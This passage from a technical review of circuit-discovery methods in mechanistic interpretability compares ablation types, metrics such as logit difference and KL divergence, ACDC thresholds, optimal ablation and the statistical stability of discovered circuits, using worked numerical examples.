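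Probability can distort comparisons like this because it is not proportional to what a component contributes. Suppose only two answers are possible. The probability of the right one is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}}}.$$

A component could always add 2 to the logit difference while the logit difference produced by the rest of the model varies.

| Logit difference without the component | Probability without it | Probability with it | Rise in probability | Rise in logit difference |
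|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 38 points | 2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points | 2 |

A researcher who keeps every component that contributes at least 10 percentage points of probability would keep this one in the middle case and drop it in the other two. The component does the same thing in all three cases and has the same logit difference score.

The starting point depends on the prompt, the corruption and whatever else the researcher has already ablated. During an ACDC search, for example, the same edge could pass a probability cutoff early on and fail it later because the search has removed other edges. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference is the more natural unit because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and each addition shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. They note that this is only approximate,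 because the model rescales the stream before computing the logits and some components respond to what earlier ones have added.

Probability can also understate the effect of components that lower the right answer's score. If the component in the example subtracted 2 instead, starting from −5, it would lower the probability only from 0.7% to 0.1%. No component could lower the probability by more than 0.7 percentage points from there, however harmful.

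Zhang and Nanda saw this happen in the IOI circuit, which contains two Negative Name Mover Heads. After token replacement, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 on average, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. A negative head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and one of the two fell short at 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and neither head met the threshold, though logit difference could still detect them.

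This failure depends on whether the experiment starts from a corrupted or a clean run. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in a corrupted run, where the right answer's probability is already low and can't fall much further. Ablating a negative head in a clean run instead raises the right answer's probability, and the effect looks small when that probability is already close to 1.

### What other metrics reward and miss

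Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, but note that it can mislead. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one. A patch that only damages the model makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's score and raises the logit difference. The patched component then appears to restore the behaviour. They advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

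Accuracy has a different problem, because it only measures whether the model ranks the right answer first. Suppose the logit difference in a corrupted run is −1.5, and restoring three components separately would raise it by 1, 1 and 2. Only the third component makes the difference positive, so only the third improves accuracy, although it contributes just half of the total increase. If the logit difference started at −2.5, none of the three would appear to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for finding a circuit. Accuracy suits the later step of testing whether a complete circuit gets the answer right.

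They expect the choice of metric to matter less at that step, because all metrics should agree on whether the circuit works. That seems too optimistic for circuits that overshoot. In the edge test by Miller and colleagues, the isolated IOI circuit reached nearly 150% of the full model's logit difference. Such a circuit would still score well on accuracy because it favours the right name, even though it does not reproduce the full model's output.

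KL divergence would penalise the overshoot, though less than an equally large shortfall. Suppose again that only two names are possible and the full model's logit difference is 3.56. A circuit that overshoots by half, reaching 5.34, has a KL divergence of 0.026. A circuit that falls short by half, at 1.78, has a KL divergence of 0.079, about three times as large.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence to handle negative components. Removing an edge from a Negative Name Mover Head raises the KL divergence, so ACDC can keep the edge. If ACDC instead removed edges whenever doing so lowered the logit difference by less than a threshold, it would remove this edge at any positive threshold, because removing it raises the logit difference.

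A circuit found with KL divergence may also include a head that raises the scores of all names equally, because removing the head makes every name less likely. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit.

The case against probability and accuracy is therefore stronger than the case for any single replacement. Probability can give a component different scores even when it does the same thing, and accuracy may not reflect a large contribution. Few researchers would want either flaw in a measure of importance. The disagreement between logit difference and KL divergence is easier to justify, because logit difference measures the choice between two names while KL divergence measures the whole output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for each experiment, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

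### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson make the most ambitious proposal for a best ablation. They argue that a component's importance should mean how much worse the model must do without it, and that the right ablation is therefore the one that leaves the model as good as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\right]$$

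where $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is the output when the component takes the value $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. The circuit experiments used KL divergence for $L$. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. It deletes whatever information the component carried about the prompt. The replacement value can also give later components misleading input, which they call spoofing. The value may carry information about a different prompt, or conflict with the rest of the network and produce activations unlike any that arose in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributed, so a good ablation should delete the information with as little spoofing as possible.

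Optimal ablation provably does the least damage of any method whose replacement value is independent of the prompt. Such a method draws its value from some distribution, so its expected loss is the average of the losses that the individual values would cause. Optimal ablation uses $a^*$, the value with the smallest loss, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. The proof covers zero ablation, mean ablation, and replacing an activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt from the same task. It does not cover using the paired corrupted prompt, because that prompt shares most of its words with the clean one and its activations may still contain useful information.

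Li and Janson tested single attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For each component, they divided the loss from optimal ablation by the loss from each alternative method, and the table gives the median ratio. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from paired corrupted prompts.

| Replacement value | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from this method | Rank correlation with paired corrupted prompts |
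|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt of the same task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from the paired corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

They attribute about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation to spoofing. The high correlation in the last row is encouraging because paired prompts are the other method likely to disturb the model little. It suggests that two such methods can agree more than two that disturb the model a lot. Optimal ablation also works when nobody can construct a suitable corrupted prompt.

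Li and Janson searched for circuits, as sets of edges, with a low loss on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. With 1,000 edges on the IOI task, circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than under paired corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under values from random prompts. For any given circuit, optimal ablation does at least as well as mean or random-prompt ablation, so the comparisons with those two methods favour it by construction. They show the size of the advantage but can't show that the edges are better chosen.

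Comparing the results with circuits that researchers found by hand is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual circuit on the IOI task and 42% lower loss on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones and 84% to 85% lower loss on IOI and 70% to 84% lower loss on Greater-Than. A researcher using those ablations would conclude that the manual circuits had missed most of what mattered. Li and Janson consider that conclusion implausible because researchers had studied both tasks so thoroughly, and they take its implausibility as evidence for optimal ablation.

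The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the manual circuits are. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with mean ablation, and their worst-case search found a large gap between the circuit and the model. The optimised constants add another uncertainty, because they are trained on the task and training could find values that make up for a missing part of the circuit.

Optimal ablation also restricts the choice of search method, because the best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit. ACDC and EAP would need new constants for every candidate circuit, so Li and Janson developed a search that adjusts the constants and the edges together. With paired corrupted prompts on the IOI task, this search found a circuit of 385 edges, less than half as many as the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss. Some of the difference between published circuits may therefore come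 from weak searches, even when researchers use the same ablation.

Li and Janson also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. At the last token of the prompt, restoring a window of five attention layers recovered up to 42.6% of the right answer's lost probability, compared with up to 20.2% with noise. In the middle layers, where noise had shown a small effect almost everywhere, the average fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The constant thus gave a sharper result than noise, whereas a different alternative to noise had given a flatter one in Zhang and Nanda's test of MLP layers. These results don't conflict, because they concern different components, but noise evidently doesn't bias every result in the same direction. Li and Janson measured these effects in probability, the metric that Zhang and Nanda advise against.

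### An adversary that chooses the ablations

A newer proposal comes from a dispute about models built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with mostly zero weights, so each neuron has only a few connections, then pruned them to isolate small circuits for particular tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the main results and presented evidence that these circuits may not reflect what the models compute.

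In the discussion of that post, the commenter who warned about ablations that cancel each other out also suggested a remedy. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversarial optimisation procedure then searches for the subset of the remaining nodes whose ablation raises the loss most. A circuit passes only if it still works when that subset is ablated.

Suppose two components outside a proposed circuit contribute +4 and −4 to the logit difference. The ordinary test ablates both, which leaves the logit difference unchanged, so neither seems to matter. An adversarial test ablates only the first, and the logit difference falls by 4. The researcher must then add components to the circuit or give up the claim that it produces the behaviour on its own.

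An unrestricted adversary can also break good circuits by finding combinations whose random side effects add up on one input. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs. The group adopted this approach in its work on splitting models into simpler parts, after initially ablating components at random. The comment gives no figures for circuits, so it is unclear how much larger a typical circuit would have to be to pass.

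Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the replacement values that make the ablated model look best, so that no component gets credit for damage that it didn't prevent. The adversary instead chooses which components to ablate to make the circuit look worst, which stops a circuit from getting credit for errors that happen to cancel. These choices are separate, so a researcher could combine the two methods. Used alone, they would probably favour circuits of different sizes.

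### One boundary or several questions

If good practice removed the disagreement, sound methods would find the same circuit, and in some cases they nearly do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, studied how Llama models follow instructions by copying activations from an instruction-tuned model into its base model on the same prompt. Two metrics gave "qualitatively similar" patterns for the later layers, which turn an instruction into output. One was the KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token probabilities, and the other was how closely the final activations pointed in a direction associated with following the instruction.

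Results therefore don't always depend on the metric. But these two metrics are both continuous and designed to track how far the base model has come to resemble the tuned one, so we should expect them to give similar results. Their agreement is only weak evidence about probability and logit difference, which gave different results in GPT-2 XL.

Changing the intervention made a much larger difference in the same study. Copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in the early layers, and the two sets had limited overlap. Sun and colleagues consider these results compatible. They interpret the activation results as showing where the model gathers and passes on information during a run, and the weight results as showing where instruction tuning stored the ability.

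*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically that, in an idealised model, patching any one of several components can flip a decision even though ablating any one of them does not. The two methods can therefore disagree without either measurement being noisy or mistaken. For example, suppose a negative score rejects an answer and two components contribute −0.5 each. Removing one leaves the score at −0.5, which still rejects the answer. Replacing one with a value of +1 from another prompt raises the score to 0.5, which reverses the decision.

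Even the recommended form of activation patching leaves open which tokens to corrupt. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the Name Mover Heads when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every combination of corruption method and metric detected all three. They suggest that the two choices of tokens trace different information, and they recommend trying several.

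The same limit applies to optimal ablation. It gives a unique answer to Li and Janson's question, which is which components respond to the particular prompt, but it cannot show that this is the right question. In the earlier example, component A added 3 to the logit difference on every prompt. A constant can reproduce that contribution exactly, so optimal ablation would leave A out of the circuit. That is correct for Li and Janson's question, but someone who wants to rebuild the behaviour from scratch needs A. Li and Janson count all the extra damage from zero ablation as spoofing, because a constant carries no information about the individual prompt. García-Carrasco and colleagues would count part of it as the loss of a supporting signal that the circuit needs.

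The strongest reason to call one method worse than another is that it fails to do what researchers use it for. Adding noise is meant to remove information, but it can also break the heads that would use that information. Measuring probability can miss harmful components, which researchers presumably want to find as well as helpful ones. Correcting these failures leaves fewer circuits worth considering, but not just one. Logit difference and KL divergence, or paired prompts and optimal constants, can both work as intended and still include different edges.

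Later work has adopted some of this advice without settling on a single method. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap between the logit differences on clean and corrupted prompts the canonical measure for IOI-type circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses logit difference for the IOI task and, for Greater-Than, the total probability of the right years minus that of the wrong ones. It also uses KL divergence for both tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main tests, but it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats the tests with mean ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it, which may be resample, mean or optimal ablation.

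## The view that importance is graded and any cutoff is a convention

Researchers who agree on an ablation and a metric still have to decide how much an edge must matter before it counts as part of the circuit. On one view, this decision has no right answer. If ablating one edge changes the output by 2 units, another by 0.3 and a third by 0.01, only the choice of threshold determines which of them belong to the circuit. People who hold this view can still find circuits useful, but they treat a list of edges as a summary of a graded quantity and expect the list to change with the threshold.

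### What ACDC's threshold limits

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues that removes edges one at a time from the output back to the input, shows what a threshold does in practice. Call the full model $G$, the graph that remains so far $H$, and that graph without the edge under test $H_{\text{new}}$. ACDC removes the edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H) < \tau.$$

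The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but the total increase can be much larger. Suppose removing each of ten edges adds 0.04 to the divergence and $\tau$ is 0.1. ACDC removes all ten and ends at 0.4. A rule that required the total divergence from the full model to stay below 0.1 would remove two edges and keep eight.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia language models and wrote the rule in this second form. But their selected circuits have divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, at least 150 times the thresholds. They measured these divergences on separate validation prompts, but that probably can't explain so large a gap, so their software most likely applied the threshold to the rise in divergence at each step.

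Conmy and colleagues also tried two variants that work with any metric $F$.

| Rule | Removes an edge if |
|---|---|
| Original ACDC | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H) < \tau$ |
| Makou and colleagues, as written | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$ |
| Variant that matches the full model | $\lvert F(H_{\text{new}})-F(G)\rvert - \lvert F(H)-F(G)\rvert < \tau$ |
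| Variant that allows only small changes | $\lvert F(H_{\text{new}})-F(H)\rvert < \tau$ |

The last rule compares each graph only with the previous one, not with the full model. It did worse than the original on the IOI task. The matching rule was unstable when the metric was logit difference, which ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. A threshold of 0.01 therefore means little unless the rule used with it is also given.

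### Two edges that back each other up

Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal into a node, and either one is enough. Removing one doesn't change the KL divergence, but removing both raises it by 1. The threshold can be any value between 0 and 1.

| Order of visits | First test | Second test | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Removing A costs 0, so A goes | Removing B now costs 1, so B stays | B |
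| B, then A | Removing B costs 0, so B goes | Removing A now costs 1, so A stays | A |

The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, although the model, prompts, ablation, metric and threshold are the same. A threshold above 1 removes both edges, so no positive threshold keeps both.

Scoring each edge separately in the full model doesn't help, because both score 0. If we average the effect of removing each edge across the two orders, A and B each score 0.5. This graded score describes the situation better than either circuit does.

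Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer to test this case. Two attention heads feed an MLP block that computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 when both heads output 1, and it falls to 0 only if both outputs drop to 0. ACDC kept one head and discarded the other. A gradient-based ranking found neither head, and a method that learns which components to mask found one of them, along with several unnecessary nodes.

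The order in which ACDC tests heads also mattered in a trained two-layer model on the induction task, where the model has seen "A B" earlier in the text and must predict "B" after the next "A". ACDC normally tests the heads in a layer from the highest index to the lowest, but on this task the opposite order was important for good results. A head's index is only a label, since renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change the model's output.

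Raising the threshold doesn't always produce a smaller version of the same circuit. Suppose removing edge A alone raises the metric by 0.1, removing edge B alone doesn't change it, removing both raises it by 1.1, and ACDC visits A first. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC keeps A and removes B. With a threshold of 0.2, it removes A and then keeps B, because removing B would now add 1.0. This complicates the graded view, because an edge's importance depends on which other edges remain, so there is no single ranking of edges to which a threshold could be applied.

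### How far the boundary moves

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the docstring task at two thresholds, using KL divergence as the metric. The last column describes the circuit that other researchers had proposed by hand.

| | Full model | $\tau=0.005$ | $\tau=0.095$ | Manual circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,377 | 258 | 34 | 37 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Mean logit difference | 0.48 | 0.58 | −1.7 | −1.6 |

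The circuit with 34 edges closely resembles the manual one, but on average both score a wrong argument name above the right one. The circuit with 258 edges scores the right name higher, as the full model does. It also includes a head that the manual study described as supporting but not essential.

On the IOI task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. With a threshold of about 0.004, it found a circuit with 443 edges. This circuit included Negative Name Mover Heads, which ACDC recovered only at very low thresholds, but also many heads that nobody had documented for the task. The two runs also divided the model into nodes differently, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the change.

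Makou and colleagues compared thresholds more systematically, using models that had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. For each model they tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next, and discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. They then chose one of the remaining thresholds.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Chosen threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence |
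|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.50 |

The figures from 32.9% to 2.6% come from different models, most of which also have different thresholds. In absolute terms, the circuit grew from about 440 edges in the smallest model to about 2,100 in the largest. The same threshold kept 32.9% of the edges in one model and 9.4% in another, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

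Within a single model, moving to a neighbouring threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. This size difference alone limits the Jaccard index of the two circuits to about 0.5.

The functional result varied much less with the threshold. Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits found with rare words do something different from circuits found with common ones. They took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency range, added them to a core common to all ranges, and measured how much accuracy rose. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other ranges as a percentage of the rise on the edges' own range. It was between 81% and 97%, and moving to a neighbouring threshold changed it by at most 5.5 percentage points.

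For this question, the circuit's boundary moved a lot and the answer hardly changed, as we would expect if the boundary were a convention. But the result doesn't show that the larger and smaller circuits work equally well. The researchers had first set aside any threshold that gave a larger circuit than another threshold without bringing it closer to the full model, so among the thresholds that remained, a smaller circuit always departs further from the full model.

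### Scores that cover every size

If no threshold is correct, a comparison of discovery methods shouldn't depend on one. Conmy and colleagues compared methods over a range of thresholds, but they counted true and false positives against circuits that researchers had identified by hand, and those researchers also had to choose what to include.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, need no reference circuit for most of their tests. For each method they build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate the faithfulness $f$ of each (0 for the fully ablated model, 1 for the full model). If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

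$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is best at 0.

The best edge to add to a circuit can depend on which score is used. Suppose edges A, B and C contribute +6, +1 and −3 to the logit difference, so the full model scores 4, and a circuit containing A has room for one more edge. Adding B gives 7, a faithfulness of 1.75, while adding C gives 3, a faithfulness of 0.75. B is the better choice under CPR because 1.75 is higher, but C is better under CMD because 0.75 is closer to 1. CPR suits a researcher looking for components that support a behaviour, and CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues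 consider both goals valid.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying harmful edges. If a method ranks edges by absolute effect, strongly harmful ones enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. With contributions of +5, +3 and −6, for example, the −6 edge enters first, and the circuit's faithfulness is then −3. The objection applies when harmful edges enter before the helpful ones they offset, but in the earlier example, where A enters first, CMD rewards the harmful edge.

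The same methods often do well on both scores. One version of EAP-IG had the best average on both. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reported that, in a later competition based on the benchmark, a combination of several methods got the best leaderboard results on both scores. However, Li and Janson's search was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR.

Integrating over size also requires deciding how much each size should count. These integrals weight equal ranges of $k$ equally, so circuits with more than half of all edges make up half of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more would have a CMD of about 0.03, which is what several leading methods scored on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In that model, 2% of the edges is about 650, nearly ten times as many as in ACDC's Greater-Than circuit. The scores are therefore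 a poor guide to circuits small enough for a person to study.

### A number for every edge

Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives up the boundary and defines a "soft circuit", which assigns every edge $e$ the number

$$c(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that edge ablated, $L$ is the metric, and the average is over prompts $x$ with answers $y$. To compare two kinds of input, Sun ranks all the edges by their scores on each and computes Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Stability is the average correlation over pairs of kinds of input. If a researcher divides the inputs in several ways, stability is the lowest of these averages.

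Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition, with a separate soft circuit for each combination of lengths, from one to eight digits per number. Linking combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five groups, including one where both numbers have the same length, one where the first is longer and one where the second is longer.

Sun expected accuracy to differ between the second and third of these groups, which a model would treat alike if it had learned that order doesn't matter in addition. The model got 70% right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when the two-digit number came first. Accuracy also dropped from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% for a six-digit number plus a seven-digit one, a pair from a different group. Length alone doesn't explain this drop, because accuracy on two seven-digit numbers was 48%.

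The second test used Phi-1.5 on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" does not change its value, but the model's soft circuits differed significantly between expressions with and without parentheses, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. Parentheses can change the value of an expression that contains "and". The soft circuits differed there too, but performance was more stable, and Sun regards the difference in circuits as appropriate. Because different circuits accompanied both a failure and a success, stability predicts generalization only if the researcher already knows which inputs should share a computation.

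Sun also found that prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy on sports questions and the stability of their soft circuits. The groups of questions were random, so the test partly measures how much the scores vary from sample to sample, as Sun acknowledges.

These correlations come from a few models and tasks, and the measure has weaknesses. Because Sun ablates one edge at a time, two edges that can each substitute for the other both score zero. This problem may have affected a test by Mueller and colleagues, who trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit. Scores from exact patching of single edges separated the circuit's edges from the others worse than random scores did, though the small number of prompts may also have contributed. A rank correlation over about 79,000 edges also depends mostly on edges that hardly matter.

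Sun still needs a cutoff for correlation to say that two inputs share a circuit. At 0.4, all the addition problems form one group, and near 1, each combination of lengths forms its own group. Sun also kept only the 200 highest-scoring components when drawing circuits for inspection.

### Readability and natural gaps

One reply to the graded view is that researchers look for circuits to understand a model, and nobody can understand 79,000 numbers. This justifies having a cutoff, but it doesn't determine where to put it. The number of edges is also a poor guide to readability. Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 edges in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, yet people can follow the circuit because its heads fall into a few classes with described roles.

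A natural gap in the scores would be a better justification for a cutoff. If five edges scored 5, 4, 3, 0.02 and 0.01, any threshold between 0.02 and 3 would keep the same three, so calling the boundary a convention would be misleading. Models compiled from a known program can have such a gap. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC with zero ablation perfectly recovered the circuits of X-Proportion and another compiled model at any positive threshold. This is presumably because the unused edges have no effect.

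Evidence from trained models points the other way, though only indirectly. Sun found that the number of groups of addition problems rises sharply once the required correlation passes about 0.6, but this reflects how similar the problems are, and the edge scores could still be spread evenly. The Pythia sweep is more relevant. Moving the threshold by a factor of 2.5 changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, as would happen if many edges had effects close to the cutoff. If there were a wide gap around the chosen thresholds, the circuits would have stayed nearly unchanged. A gap could still exist at much higher or lower thresholds or on other tasks, and ACDC's circuits also depend on the order in which it removes edges. Plotting the edge scores for several tasks and models would test this more directly.

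## The view that discovered circuits are noisy estimates

When many edges have effects close to the threshold, small measurement errors determine which edges enter the circuit. Some error is unavoidable because researchers average each edge's effect over a limited number of prompts, and another set of similar prompts would give a slightly different average. Méloux and colleagues therefore argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and needs error bars. Circuit papers often present one circuit from one dataset without estimating how much the circuit would change with another dataset.

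The study looks at how a circuit may change when the researcher uses different prompts or different settings, such as another ablation. Using more prompts can reduce the variation due to prompts, but it can't be expected to reduce the variation due to settings, since two ablations may measure different things.

### From single prompts to a circuit

As described earlier, the selection rule acts on the average of an edge's effects $S(e,x,x')$ on individual prompt pairs. The researcher wants the average over the whole distribution of pairs that express the task,

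$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[S(e,x,x')\right],$$

but can only compute the average over a sample of $n$ pairs. If the effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ across pairs, the sample average has a standard error of $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$.

To measure $\sigma_e$, Méloux and colleagues ablated individual edges of GPT-2 small on each prompt of the Greater-Than and IOI tasks. On Greater-Than, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its mean. When they scored the edges with EAP, the gradient approximation, the scores were smaller overall, but their standard deviation often exceeded their mean.

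These figures describe single prompts. The average over 100 prompts has a standard error one tenth of the single-prompt standard deviation, so even an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough for edges far from the threshold.

The variation in exact effects isn't measurement error either, because the edge really does matter more on some prompts than on others.

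### An edge just below the threshold

Suppose an edge has a true mean effect of 0.095 and a standard deviation of 0.095, and the researcher keeps edges that score above 0.1. With unlimited data, the edge would be excluded from the circuit. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.0095, and the edge is included whenever the sample average is more than 0.005 too high. That is about half a standard error, so it happens in roughly 30% of samples.

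| Prompts | Standard error | Samples in which the edge gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0095 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00095 | almost none |

An edge with a mean and standard deviation of 0.15 would be included in the circuit more than 99.9% of the time with 100 prompts. Sampling noise therefore mostly affects edges whose means are near the threshold.

A few such edges can lower the Jaccard index a lot. Suppose the ten most important edges always get in and 20 others each get in 30% of the time, independently. Two circuits from different samples would then share about 11.8 edges on average and contain about 20.2 between them, for a Jaccard index of about 0.58.

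### Three ways of changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) and three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement). They selected the 30 edges with the highest absolute scores and, if these didn't connect the input to the output, added more until they did, up to 2,000.

The study varied the prompts by bootstrap resampling, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. For each method, the study measured the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

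The subject–verb prompts weren't paraphrased, so the published averages don't all cover the same tasks. The columns marked "same tasks" leave subject–verb agreement out of all three averages.

| Change | Jaccard index, published | Jaccard index, same tasks | Circuit error, published | Circuit error, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
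| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

Under bootstrap resampling, the two Llama models had Jaccard indices of 0.33 to 0.42 on IOI and Greater-Than, compared with 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI. GPT-2 small had an index of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but its circuit for that task had only one edge under almost every setting.

Méloux and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than under sampling noise. This is puzzling because new datasets contain sampling noise too, so two independent datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Paraphrasing could give more stable results if it keeps the same names and years, but that wouldn't explain why results on new datasets were also so stable.

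The bootstrap experiments probably differed from the new-dataset experiments in some other way. On IOI, the Llama circuits had errors of 0.66 and 0.69 under bootstrap resampling but only 0.15 and 0.22 with new datasets. The IOI prompts came from two sources, an existing dataset and a generator. If the bootstrap used the existing dataset and the new datasets came from the generator, the gap may partly reflect differences between the prompts. On Greater-Than, the errors were similar but the overlap was still lower under bootstrap resampling, which could happen if the new datasets were larger. The result is therefore weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling.

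### Seven settings for one model

The study also varied the discovery settings while keeping the prompts fixed. The next table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Each cell shows the number of edges in the circuit, then its Jaccard index with the median circuit, which is apparently the most typical of the seven. EAP-IG can move either the input or the internal activations step by step from corrupted to clean, while the method in the last row uses only the two endpoints.

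| Scoring method | Scores combined by | Ablation | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | resample | 23; 0.417 | 3; 0.286 | 18; 0.536 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | resample | 17; 0.098 | 12; 0.125 | 24; 0.531 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | resample | 10; 0.086 | 6; 1.000 | 21; 0.840 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 28; 1.000 | 7; 0.182 | 24; 0.960 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean at each position | 33; 0.298 | 6; 1.000 | 22; 0.808 |
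| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | resample | 16; 0.571 | 7; 0.182 | 25; 1.000 |
| Endpoints only | sum | resample | 16; 0.419 | 9; 0.071 | 16; 0.577 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the methods don't converge on one circuit. The lowest overlap scores support this less than they seem to, because the circuits are so small. The score of 0.071 on IOI is for circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge, and sharing a second would have raised it to 0.15. The score of 0.086 on Greater-Than is for circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which couldn't have scored above 0.36 even if the larger had contained every edge of the smaller.

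That second comparison also changes two settings at once, the ablation and the way of combining scores. Changing only the ablation, from mean to resample, gave 0.571. The edge counts imply that all 16 edges of the resample circuit were also in the mean circuit, so the switch removed 12 edges and added none.

A more serious problem is that many of the circuits reproduce the model poorly. All seven IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, and the subject–verb agreement circuits disagreed with it on 73% to 76%. The five IOI circuits found with resample ablation all had an error of 0.69, even though one had six edges and the other four each shared at most two edges with it. We would expect this if such small circuits hardly affected the output, so that each test mostly measured the ablated model. In the Llama model without instruction tuning, even a circuit of 448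 edges had an error of 0.59.

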